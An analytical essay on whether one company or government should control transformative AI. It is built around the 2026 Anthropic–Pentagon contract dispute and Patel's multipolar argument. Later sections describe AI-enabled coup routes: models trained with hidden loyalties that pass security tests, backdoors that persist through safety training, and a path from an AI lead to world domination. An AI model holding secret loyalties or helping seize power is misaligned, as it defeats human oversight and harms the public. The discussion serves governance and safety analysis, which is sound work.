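# Single-Actor Control of Transformative AI: The Democratic Objection and the Multipolar Reply

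## The 2026 dispute that raised the question

Single-actor control of transformative AI means that one company, government or small group alone can build or command the most capable AI. Critics of private control argue on democratic grounds that no chief executive should hold that much power, because voters cannot remove one. A common reply is that this situation will not arise, because several independent actors will have comparable AI and none will be able to dictate to the rest, a condition called multipolarity. The disagreement reached a wide public in February and March 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War disputed the terms of a military contract.

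Transformative AI means AI able to change economic and military power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The definition depends only on a system's effects, so a system can qualify without being conscious or thinking like a person. A program that only beats every human at chess would not qualify, because it would not change what countries can produce or which of them can defeat the others. Dwarkesh Patel, a writer and podcaster, argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI resembles industrialization more than any single weapon. He forecast that within 20 years AIs would make up 99% of the workforce in the military, the government and private business. The 2026 dispute concerned far weaker systems.

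No company makes AI from raw silicon by itself. The supply chain has six layers, each formed by a different kind of supplier. Lithography companies build the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Chip fabricators, or foundries, turn those wafers into chips. Memory manufacturers supply the chips that hold data close to the processor and feed it in fast enough to keep the processor busy. Processor designers design the chips that do the arithmetic, and mostly pay foundries to make them. Data center operators house, power and cool thousands of processors, and many rent out the computing time. Model developers use that computing time to train models, which are programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A layer is a bottleneck if it has so few suppliers that one refusal can stop everyone downstream.

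A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the usual examples. These companies keep the parameters, or weights, of their best models to themselves and sell access, so they can set conditions and withdraw the service from a customer who breaks them. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anybody with suitable hardware can then run the model without asking. The maker may attach a license but cannot take the copies back. A frontier developer can also publish its weights, so one company can be both. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observed, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models and could fall back on them if every large company refused to supply it.

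### A contract with two exceptions

Seven former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, with AI safety as its stated purpose. It sells a model called Claude, which writes text and computer code and can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), with which the company later sued the government, Claude was reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and it gave Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI agreements with the same ceiling. (The department is the former Department of Defense. President Trump renamed it by executive order in September 2025, although the older name stands in the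 statute of 1949.)

Anthropic's usage policy is a list of things that customers promise not to do with Claude, and the list for the military was short. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the version in force in January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human taking part. Anthropic had only the department's promise to keep to these limits. It could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems.

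In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring AI models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel. The department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up all but two. According to Anthropic, the department then extended the demand from the new platform to every present and future deployment of Claude.

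On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), he told senior staff that they must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," and ordered "any lawful use" language added to every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) explained that this held AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force. The department had long said it preferred a stricter standard, meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Hegseth did not explicitly withdraw that preference, so commanders had to work out for themselves how much of it still applied.

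The department objected to the exceptions partly on practical grounds. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, traced the dispute over autonomous weapons to a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense program. But officials more often raised the question of who decides how the product is used. A supplier that can forbid or cut off particular uses of its product effectively has a veto, and Michael believed that Anthropic wanted one. He later said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage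 policy itself.

The suspicion grew after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January. Officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through software from Palantir, a defense contractor. An Anthropic employee later discussed the raid with a Palantir executive, who thought the employee disapproved and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reproduces this account from Semafor. Anthropic denied having objected, and nobody disputes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon so before any sanctions were imposed.

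### The refusal

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy attended, and the government has not contested her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military procurement, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law he could use to try to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

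Amodei (2026) answered on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but defended the two exceptions on separate grounds. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government may buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble them into a full picture of any person's life, and do so for the whole population. On weapons, he objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, and complained that the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the systems reliable. He also thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated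 Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

The department denied wanting either thing. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal," or in weapons that operate without human involvement. ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026) reports both his statement and Anthropic's complaint that the latest draft contract had made "virtually no progress" on either point. Officials told CBS News that the restrictions did not need to be put in writing because federal law and internal policy already covered both uses. Michael added that at some level "you have to trust your military to do the right thing." The department said it was defending its own authority. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'* quotes Parnell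 as writing, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. In Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026), Michael said a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things."

On surveillance, Parnell was talking about something the law forbids, while Amodei's example was a practice the law permits. A promise to stay within the law, however sincere, would therefore not have addressed Amodei's concern. The department may have been planning such a practice. Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*, pointed to reporting that the talks had really failed over a Pentagon plan to analyze commercial bulk data on Americans. The disagreement over weapons looks narrower. Both sides expected more autonomy in time but disagreed about who should judge when a model was ready.

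At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military," and wrote that the commander in chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to its knowledge, the exceptions had not affected a single government mission. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights and promised to go to court. In August, a federal court held the order and the designation unlawful.

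### OpenAI's replacement agreement

By that night the department had another supplier, OpenAI. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three red lines for the company's work on classified systems. Two were Anthropic's, and the third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But OpenAI's contract also permits "all lawful purposes," the phrase Anthropic had refused, and most of the limits that follow refer back to existing rules. For example, the department may not let the system direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," which leaves other cases open. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was content with that because, in Sun's summary, he thought an elected government, not a private company, should define ethical use.

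OpenAI relied more on engineering than on contract wording. It would run its models only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, keep full control of its own safety software, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and have engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. Anthropic had none of this on the department's systems. So OpenAI, which deferred to the government on the rules, kept by its own account the better means of detecting and blocking a breach. This casts some doubt on the idea that the department objected to vetoes as such. OpenAI also maintained that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the contract, because it refers to the rules as they stand today. The clauses it published give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the general references to applicable law and department policy.

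Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, said that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the same compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If so, OpenAI's terms soon improved on that offer. Altman faced a backlash and conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy," as Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) records. On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits deliberate tracking or surveillance of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information." This matches Amodei's example almost exactly, though it covers only deliberate surveillance. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. It was still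 negotiating with Anthropic as well. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft, saying "I think we are very close here." The letter formally designating Anthropic a supply chain risk arrived the same day.

Before the deadline, Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* why the department had not simply changed suppliers at the start. He had heard that only Claude was connected to the classified systems and that connecting a competitor would be a nuisance. Hegseth had announced in January that xAI's model, Grok, would join those networks, but Alexander had heard that the department wanted something better. Anthropic was thus close to being the military's only source of frontier AI for classified work, because it had invested early in clearances and partnerships. Other companies could build comparable models, and one of them replaced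 Anthropic within hours of the break.

The larger worry was about a company that nobody could replace. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, asked on X whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argued in early March that the United States could not tolerate a private company whose AI might grow into a rival to its armed forces. Patel answered on March 11 that he would agree if only one company could build such AI and no other could catch up, but he expected many firms to compete at each layer of the supply chain.

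## The argument and what each premise implies

In his March essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel was answering Thompson and also Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Patel granted both men that in one case it "would not be acceptable" to leave AI to a private company, but he did not expect that case to arise. His argument runs as follows:

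1. If only one entity can build the robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead is insurmountable, and there is reason to fear that it could take over the world, then that entity must not be a private company.
2. Each layer of the AI supply chain will have many competing companies.
3. So more than one entity will be able to build the robot armies and superhuman hackers.
4. So the situation described in step 1 will not arise.

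An entity can meet some of the three conditions in step 1 without meeting the others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, so its lead as sole holder proved surmountable. A company could also keep a permanent lead in translation software, for example, without frightening anybody. The third condition concerns what the entity could do and what others may reasonably fear, so it can hold long before anyone attempts a takeover, and even if the people in charge are decent. Patel does not say who would decide whether the fear was reasonable.

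The prohibition applies only if all three conditions hold, so Patel needs only one of them to fail. Two developers with comparable AI would make the first condition false. His forecast is considerably stronger than that, though how much stronger depends on the version. In the essay he expects AI to be "much more multi-polar" than his opponents do. In the audio version, Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), he says "very multipolar." He needs some of this extra strength because the layers depend on one another. If a single company made all the lithography machines and served only one customer, that customer might soon have no rivals, even if there had been many model developers before.

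Aschenbrenner forecast "2-3 or so leading players" because he expected training to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and companies had stopped publishing their best methods. Patel counts half a dozen competitors to Anthropic, although elsewhere in the essay he discusses the worry that there are only three leading companies. By either count, more than one entity could build the dangerous systems. The two disagree more about whether a handful of private developers is safe than about whether there will be a monopoly, and Patel's conditional does not resolve the question of safety.

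### What the forecast leaves open

If the forecast is right, step 1 does not apply, but it does not follow that private control is acceptable. Drawing that conclusion would be denying the antecedent, like inferring that a street is dry because it hasn't rained, when somebody may have washed it. To conclude that private companies may build transformative AI, Patel needs a further premise, roughly that competition restrains each company enough.

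He comes closest to supplying it when he discusses what the government could have done in February. He argues that the government's case for overriding Anthropic's property rights is "extremely weak if it can just make a voluntary contract" with a competitor. This is a good argument about access, because a buyer with several sellers has no need to seize one of them. It has much less bearing on what a seller might do with its own product. A company with superhuman hackers could use them even if a rival had them too, unless the rival was able and willing to stop it.

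On a more charitable reading, Patel starts from a presumption that free societies leave production in private hands, treats an unbeatable monopoly as the best reason for an exception, and finds that this reason doesn't apply to AI. This reading avoids the fallacy, but it rules out only one reason for taking AI out of private hands, and his opponents can offer others.

The conditional's conclusion is as limited as its premise. It rules out a private company as sole holder without naming a replacement, and Patel does not propose the government. "Nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence," he writes, and the shortcomings of private companies do not make the Pentagon or the White House any better suited. One could also conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, but Patel does not go that far. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic,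 the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) considers other holders. It discusses returning OpenAI to its nonprofit roots or turning both companies into university research centers, before settling on public ownership and operation. Its reason is that private investors may find that AI is unprofitable, which is unrelated to monopoly.

Some people believe that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects something close to the case Patel thinks unlikely. On the *All-In* podcast in August, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might be "the only private company in the world at some point." Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports the exchange. The remark is secondhand, and it fits poorly with Amodei's statement, also reported by Fortune, that he is deeply uncomfortable with AI companies regulating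 themselves.

### Three arguments for state control

In Stratechery, Thompson took his premise from Amodei, who in January had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson asked what would follow if Amodei meant it. Nuclear weapons change what other countries dare to do. The United States could bomb Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but not North Korea, which has them. If AI becomes that powerful, a company that builds it and insists on deciding how the military may use it has a power base that could rival the military. Thompson thought that either the company would accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove its chief executive. He thought current models were obviously too weak to pose such a threat, and based his argument on where AI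 was heading.

Thompson meant this as a prediction. In an interview with TBPN, a live technology talk show, he regretted not having written that he wasn't judging the government's conduct. He had used "intolerable" to mean intolerable to those with power. He argued that laws and property rights last only as long as the people who can successfully use violence go along with them. Such a prediction cannot contradict Patel's claim about what is acceptable, because states may well crush companies that have done nothing wrong. But Thompson also stated preferences. He wrote that he would rather see the US government wield such power than Amodei, and that he wanted an elected president and Congress to make the decisions.

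In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, objected to Thompson's shift from describing how powerful actors behave to telling everyone else to accept it. He also doubted that Thompson had explained the dispute at hand. He argued that a government that feared private superweapons would worry about the whole industry, ask Congress for new powers and try to stop the designs from leaking to China, but this one punished a single company. That company's rivals had offered the government looser contract terms, which would hardly make them safe if the government's real worry was private superweapons.

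Events in June fit Thompson's prediction better. Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable. The White House was dissatisfied with Anthropic's response and used its export powers to bar foreign nationals in the United States and everyone abroad from using the model. According to the blog New Savanna (2026), Anthropic treated the rule as an order to shut Fable down, and the two sides began negotiating its return. Anthropic had strong competitors at the time, so a government evidently may act against a developer that has no monopoly. But the immediate trigger was a security flaw, not a claim to independence from the state. Thompson, summarizing his own later article in Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War*, calls the administration "very likely wrong about Fable" but leaves the responsibility with Anthropic.

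Luckey's argument is about democracy and does not depend on the number of companies. In the post that Stratechery reproduces, he supports it by pointing out that contractual limits are vague. Even a seemingly simple ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defense requires somebody to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. They would have to decide, for example, whether it is defensive to protect an asset during an attack, or to park a carrier group off the coast of a country that regards the United States as the aggressor. Whoever decides is making military policy, and Luckey wants that to be people whom voters can remove. Ten suppliers with different limits would only mean more executives making policy.

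Patel accepts a good part of this. He writes that, as defense secretary, he would probably have turned down the deal with Anthropic. He compares it to Elon Musk reserving the right to cut the military off from Starlink, his satellite internet service, if Musk judged that Congress had not authorized a war. No army can give a supplier a kill switch on technology its operations rely on. But Patel's remedy is to buy from another supplier. He denies that an elected leader who wants to spy on citizens or punish political opponents has a right to a company's help.

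Wiblin thinks Luckey's appeal to democracy conflates the claim that elected leaders should command the armed forces with the claim that citizens must supply whatever those leaders ask for or face ruin. He associates the second claim with China and North Korea. He adds that in a YouGov/Economist poll, Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. A poll cannot settle who has the authority, but this one makes it harder to describe the restrictions as imposed on an unwilling public. Alexander had made a related point about the Defense Production Act in Astral Codex Ten, arguing that the system is working as intended if the government has to compel unwilling scientists openly and faces bad publicity and awkward questions from Congress for doing so.

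These replies to Luckey depend on the multipolar forecast more than they seem to. A company's right to refuse does the public little harm while the army can go to a competitor. Without a competitor, a refusal would deny the country the capability altogether, and Luckey's question about who decides would be much harder to avoid.

Aschenbrenner made the longest case for public control in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and asked readers to imagine Uber improvising the atomic bomb. Like Thompson, he described his main claim as a prediction, and he expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He also argued that such a project would be the best of several bad options.

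His first reason is the chain of command. A chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government without needing the staff's cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. He thinks controls inside the companies are so poor that a rogue employee might do it unnoticed. Courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested," apparently a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. Aschenbrenner also anticipates the multipolar reply. He argues that the US military could already seize power or kill almost every civilian in the country, and that private companies with their own nuclear arsenals are not what prevents it.

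He also treats competition as a danger in itself. Rival companies may race through the most hazardous stage of development because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. He also thinks private companies cannot protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that this alone is enough to require a government project. Theft would create a kind of multipolarity by spreading superintelligence to dozens of hostile states. If he is right, adding competitors makes matters worse, and Patel's missing premise is false.

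Aschenbrenner imagines a project something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which need not involve outright nationalization. It might be a joint venture of AI labs, cloud companies and the government. Congress would provide the money and some of the oversight. He admits he is not confident the government would be competent.

His own premises expose a more serious weakness in his trust in old institutions. If a chief executive could stage a coup because AI had replaced the employees, a president could do so once AI had replaced the soldiers, because there would be no officers left to refuse. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* similarly complains that "the government" is a collection of individuals with their own incentives, some of them monstrous.

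### One holder or several, private or public

The economics writer Noah Smith attacked the multipolar reply more directly than any of these three. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* starts from the state's monopoly on force. He argues that a government can no longer make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it, which is why Americans may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. In his view, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth" if Anthropic alone had an obedient superintelligence, and if several companies each had one, their chief executives would be warlords whom every government would have to obey.

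Smith compares each company with the state, whereas Patel compares the companies with one another. Competition can keep the companies evenly matched while all of them become more powerful than the government. A government with an army can prevent this by buying AI from several companies and so staying ahead of each, but it can buy only what they choose to sell. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic declined to release its most powerful model, Mythos, to the public. The US government was able to preview it because Anthropic chose to allow it.

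There are thus four cases: one private holder, one public holder, several private holders, and several public holders. The table gives each writer's view of each case.

| | One company | Several companies | One government | Several governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patel** | Unacceptable if its lead is insurmountable and it might take over the world | What he expects; wants laws against particular uses | No improvement on private companies | Has asked why America and China could not both have it |
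| **Thompson** | The state will not tolerate it | Wide access and open models are safer, but every company must stay subordinate | Better than one company; a rival state may attack to prevent it | Safer if China also depends on Taiwan's chips |
| **Luckey** | Executives must not set military policy | Same objection | Acceptable if voters can remove those in charge | No view in his post |
| **Aschenbrenner** | Its chief executive could stage a coup | Companies would race and leak their secrets | The only sane option, if American and competent | Wants an alliance of democracies; fears a race with China |
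| **Smith** | An emperor | Warlords | States need a monopoly on force | Expects every state to try to seize control |

No one in this debate defends the first case. Although they disagree, Patel and Thompson both want AI to spread. Thompson opposes limiting it to a few closed systems, which would give their owners "unimaginable power," and he thinks the best defense against AI will be more AI. But he does not accept a company claiming independence from the state, whether or not it has competitors.

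"Holder" could mean whoever builds the AI or whoever commands it. Luckey objects to manufacturers deciding how the army fights. He can hardly object to private manufacture itself, since he founded a private weapons company. His position would allow even a single private builder, if it gave up any say over how the AI is used. Patel's conditional is rightly about the builder, because a company able to take over the world with its robot army would be dangerous even if it had signed a contract promising to obey.

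Control by one government can also look much like control by one company to people abroad. Aschenbrenner wants Western labs to merge into the national effort, which would deliberately leave a single holder in the United States. He would include allies and offer other countries the peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own projects. Thompson fears that if America had very powerful AI and China did not, China's best move would be to bomb the Taiwanese chip plants on which American AI depends. He would therefore let Chinese companies buy chips a generation or two old and have their own designs made in Taiwan, accepting that this would improve China's AI. In a 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel asked why the two countries could not each have "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," Amodei's phrase for AI of this power.

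### Nuclear weapons and industrialization

People who favor state control usually compare AI to nuclear weapons. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the investment firm a16z, makes this comparison in a thought experiment. A private company called McBombalds develops the bomb and keeps its own arsenal, with the power to disable the kill switch, while assuring everyone that its executives are trustworthy. Patel agrees that if such a company were the only one able to build nuclear weapons, no government would let it veto their use. He denies that AI is like this, partly because AI has several developers and partly because a bomb "does one thing" and AI does thousands.

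Aschenbrenner had already answered the second point. Nuclear technology also has more than one use: the government kept the weapons, and private companies later built power stations. Boeing made bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. So a technology can have many uses and still begin as a state project. He considers his proposal generous to business by nuclear standards, since private companies make components for nuclear weapons but may not possess a finished one.

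The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails in other ways. Thompson pointed out to TBPN that inspectors can track fissile material and spot an enrichment plant, whereas model weights are software. He also stressed that the government paid for the first bombs and so owned them from the start. AI companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, far more than government contracts are worth, and could recover it only by selling to everyone. Thompson compared this with the early years of Intel, when its co-founder Robert Noyce would sell chips to the government but refused to design chips for it, because he needed a larger market. A government that took AI for itself would therefore have to replace the revenue from other customers or let the companies keep selling to them.

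The LessWrong commenter thinks the comparison with a private nuclear arsenal understates the danger of AI. Nobody can create a utopia with nuclear weapons, or even force others to build one by threatening to use them, so such an arsenal is a poor tool for anyone who wants to rule. An obedient superintelligence, however, could work out how to reshape the world and then do it.

Amodei has since used a slightly different comparison. In a June 2026 essay, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, he wrote that the most powerful systems may come to "look less like airplanes and automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials." Private companies do hold nuclear materials. American power companies, for example, run reactors on enriched uranium under strict federal licenses. Taken literally, then, the new comparison supports regulating private developers heavily, not abolishing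 them.

Patel prefers to compare AI to industrialization. The Industrial Revolution led to aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and eventually nuclear bombs, none of which a 17th-century European could have understood. Free societies banned or regulated the dangerous uses rather than giving the state control of all industry, and Patel would do the same with AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers some support, arguing that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

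Regulating by use is harder with AI because one model has many uses. An inspector can tell a plant that fills gas shells from one that makes tractors, but the same model can write payroll software and attack a power grid. Smith expects AI agents will soon be able to carry out attacks themselves, not just explain how. He concedes that society tolerates some dangerous general-purpose machines, such as cars, because banning them would wreck the economy. Speed also makes regulation harder. Industrial weapons appeared over generations, so legislators had time to see each one before banning it, but Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months in superintelligence could decide a war.

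The history is also more mixed than Patel suggests. Free societies have commandeered industry when they thought their survival was at stake, and the Defense Production Act dates from one such period. In 1952 President Truman went further and seized most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court made him return them, which somewhat supports Patel's argument. The record abroad supports it less. Industrialization was highly multipolar, with Britain, France, Germany and others competing in every branch of manufacturing, yet between them they conquered most of Africa.

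## What one actor with an exclusive lead could do

Even the European conquest of Africa needed many willing people. France took much of West Africa with African soldiers under French officers, who could not have gone far if those soldiers had refused to serve. Patel's conditional concerns an actor that would not have to persuade anyone to fight for it, such as a company with robot armies. But a developer's lead is in software, and an army also requires metal, factories and fuel, so some explanation is needed of how the lead would produce an army.

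### The people who could refuse

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power, usually by people who already hold some of it. The plotters are few and need many others to obey them. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, entered Berlin with mutinous troops and declared himself chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut off much of the city's water, gas and electricity. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders of the KGB's special forces declined to attack, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

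Refusing orders does not always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese leadership removed him and sent the army in anyway. Refusal stops a seizure of power only if it spreads faster than the leaders can find substitutes. It can also help the people seizing power. Kapp reached the ministries in the first place because army commanders would not fire on fellow soldiers to defend the elected government.

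AI labor would give leaders an almost unlimited supply of substitutes for human workers. Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which its owner could run in millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If 50 million such geniuses appeared in one country, he writes, one danger a national security advisor should fear is that a dictator or a rogue company might control them. Kapp lacked people to draft decrees, keep accounts and run the waterworks. Systems like these could do the paperwork and, with suitable robots, run the waterworks and guard the ministries.

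This could happen without anyone planning it. Ministries and armies would automate to save money or keep up with a rival, and their staff would gradually lose the power to bring the state to a halt. It could also happen before every job was automated. A regime that still needed nurses and truck drivers would suffer in a general strike, but it could hold out much longer if machines did the policing. The most important jobs to watch are therefore probably those in the armed forces, the police and communications, which may be a small part of the economy.

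People also need time to refuse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At that speed, Kapp's opponents would have had less than ten hours to organize a general strike.

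### How an AI-enabled coup might happen

The most detailed analysis is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They argue that AI more capable than humans would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. The paper identifies three new dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, loyalties that a developer hides in a system, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Davidson's podcast interview with Daniel Filan about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI.

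A head of state or military commander is best placed to use openly loyal systems. As the army and ministries replace people with AI, he has the AI obey him personally. Little of this has to be secret. A president could argue that an army should obey its commander in chief, and the public might not notice that the AI was loyal to him personally until he gave an illegal order. He would need AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials, wide use of it in the state, and control over the instructions that determine whom it obeys, but he would not need a lead over anyone.

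Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments and developers to agree in advance that such systems must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. The systems would then refuse in place of people, which might even be an improvement, since they have no families for a superior to threaten. But somebody has to write the rule and approve later changes to it, and if that person is the president, the rule will not restrain him for long.

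The danger of hidden loyalties comes mainly from inside AI companies. The head of a company, or an employee with enough access, could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its buyer. The paper gives the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. The insider would have to alter the training without colleagues noticing, get the model past every inspection, and then wait for a government to put it in a powerful position. If the company used the model to help build its successors, the model might pass the loyalty on to them.

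Some evidence suggests that inspection would be hard. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the bad behavior. But a reaction to one cue is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, and Hubinger's team did not have to hide its work from anyone. Davidson and his coauthors recommend audits for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupt model could not control all of them.

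Senior people in an AI project or in the government could keep exclusive access to the best systems and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public or break into computers. They could build up power this way until they were able to stage a coup. They could start without an army of robots or a hidden instruction in the systems, but they would need a real lead in these skills, enough processors to run many copies, and colleagues who either agreed or did not know. The paper's remedy is to share the strongest systems with several parties, such as other branches of government, and to let outsiders see how the project uses them.

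Patel's forecast of many competing companies directly addresses only exclusive access. If six companies have superhuman hackers, none has them exclusively. Competition helps against hidden loyalties if the government spreads its purchases, but the other five companies would give no protection to an army that found one model best and installed it everywhere. Competition among suppliers hardly helps against a president with openly loyal systems, because all six might sell him what he asked for. If one refused, he could turn to another, as the department did in February.

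### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

A coup captures one state, but Patel's conditional is about the whole world. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination." An actor could have this advantage and never use it. The standard is very demanding. A company could overthrow the American government and still be unable to dominate China. It could also do enormous damage without being able to rule anything afterward.

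Patel's third condition, that there be reason to fear the actor could take over the world, is therefore stricter than necessary for an argument about democracy. If a company took away Americans' right to vote, they would have lost their democracy even if China remained independent.

An actor that used a decisive strategic advantage could create what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level." That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. He also allows that a moral code could count if everyone followed it and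 enforced it on everyone else. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races and stop a state or a small elite from abusing a technological lead. His main worry was that a bad one would have no rivals. When a single country ruins itself, its people can emigrate, its competitors can overtake it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, which he thought surveillance and mind control might make permanent. He still thought that life originating on Earth would, more likely than not, eventually form a singleton of some kind.

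Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out how some writers get from a software lead to world domination. They call this view the dominance doctrine. It runs as follows:

1. AI takes over AI research, and the leader's advantage grows until nobody can catch up.
2. The leader uses its AI to invent and produce new weapons, along with defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.
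3. The leader forces all other AI programs to stop, either by threatening their owners or by attacking them.

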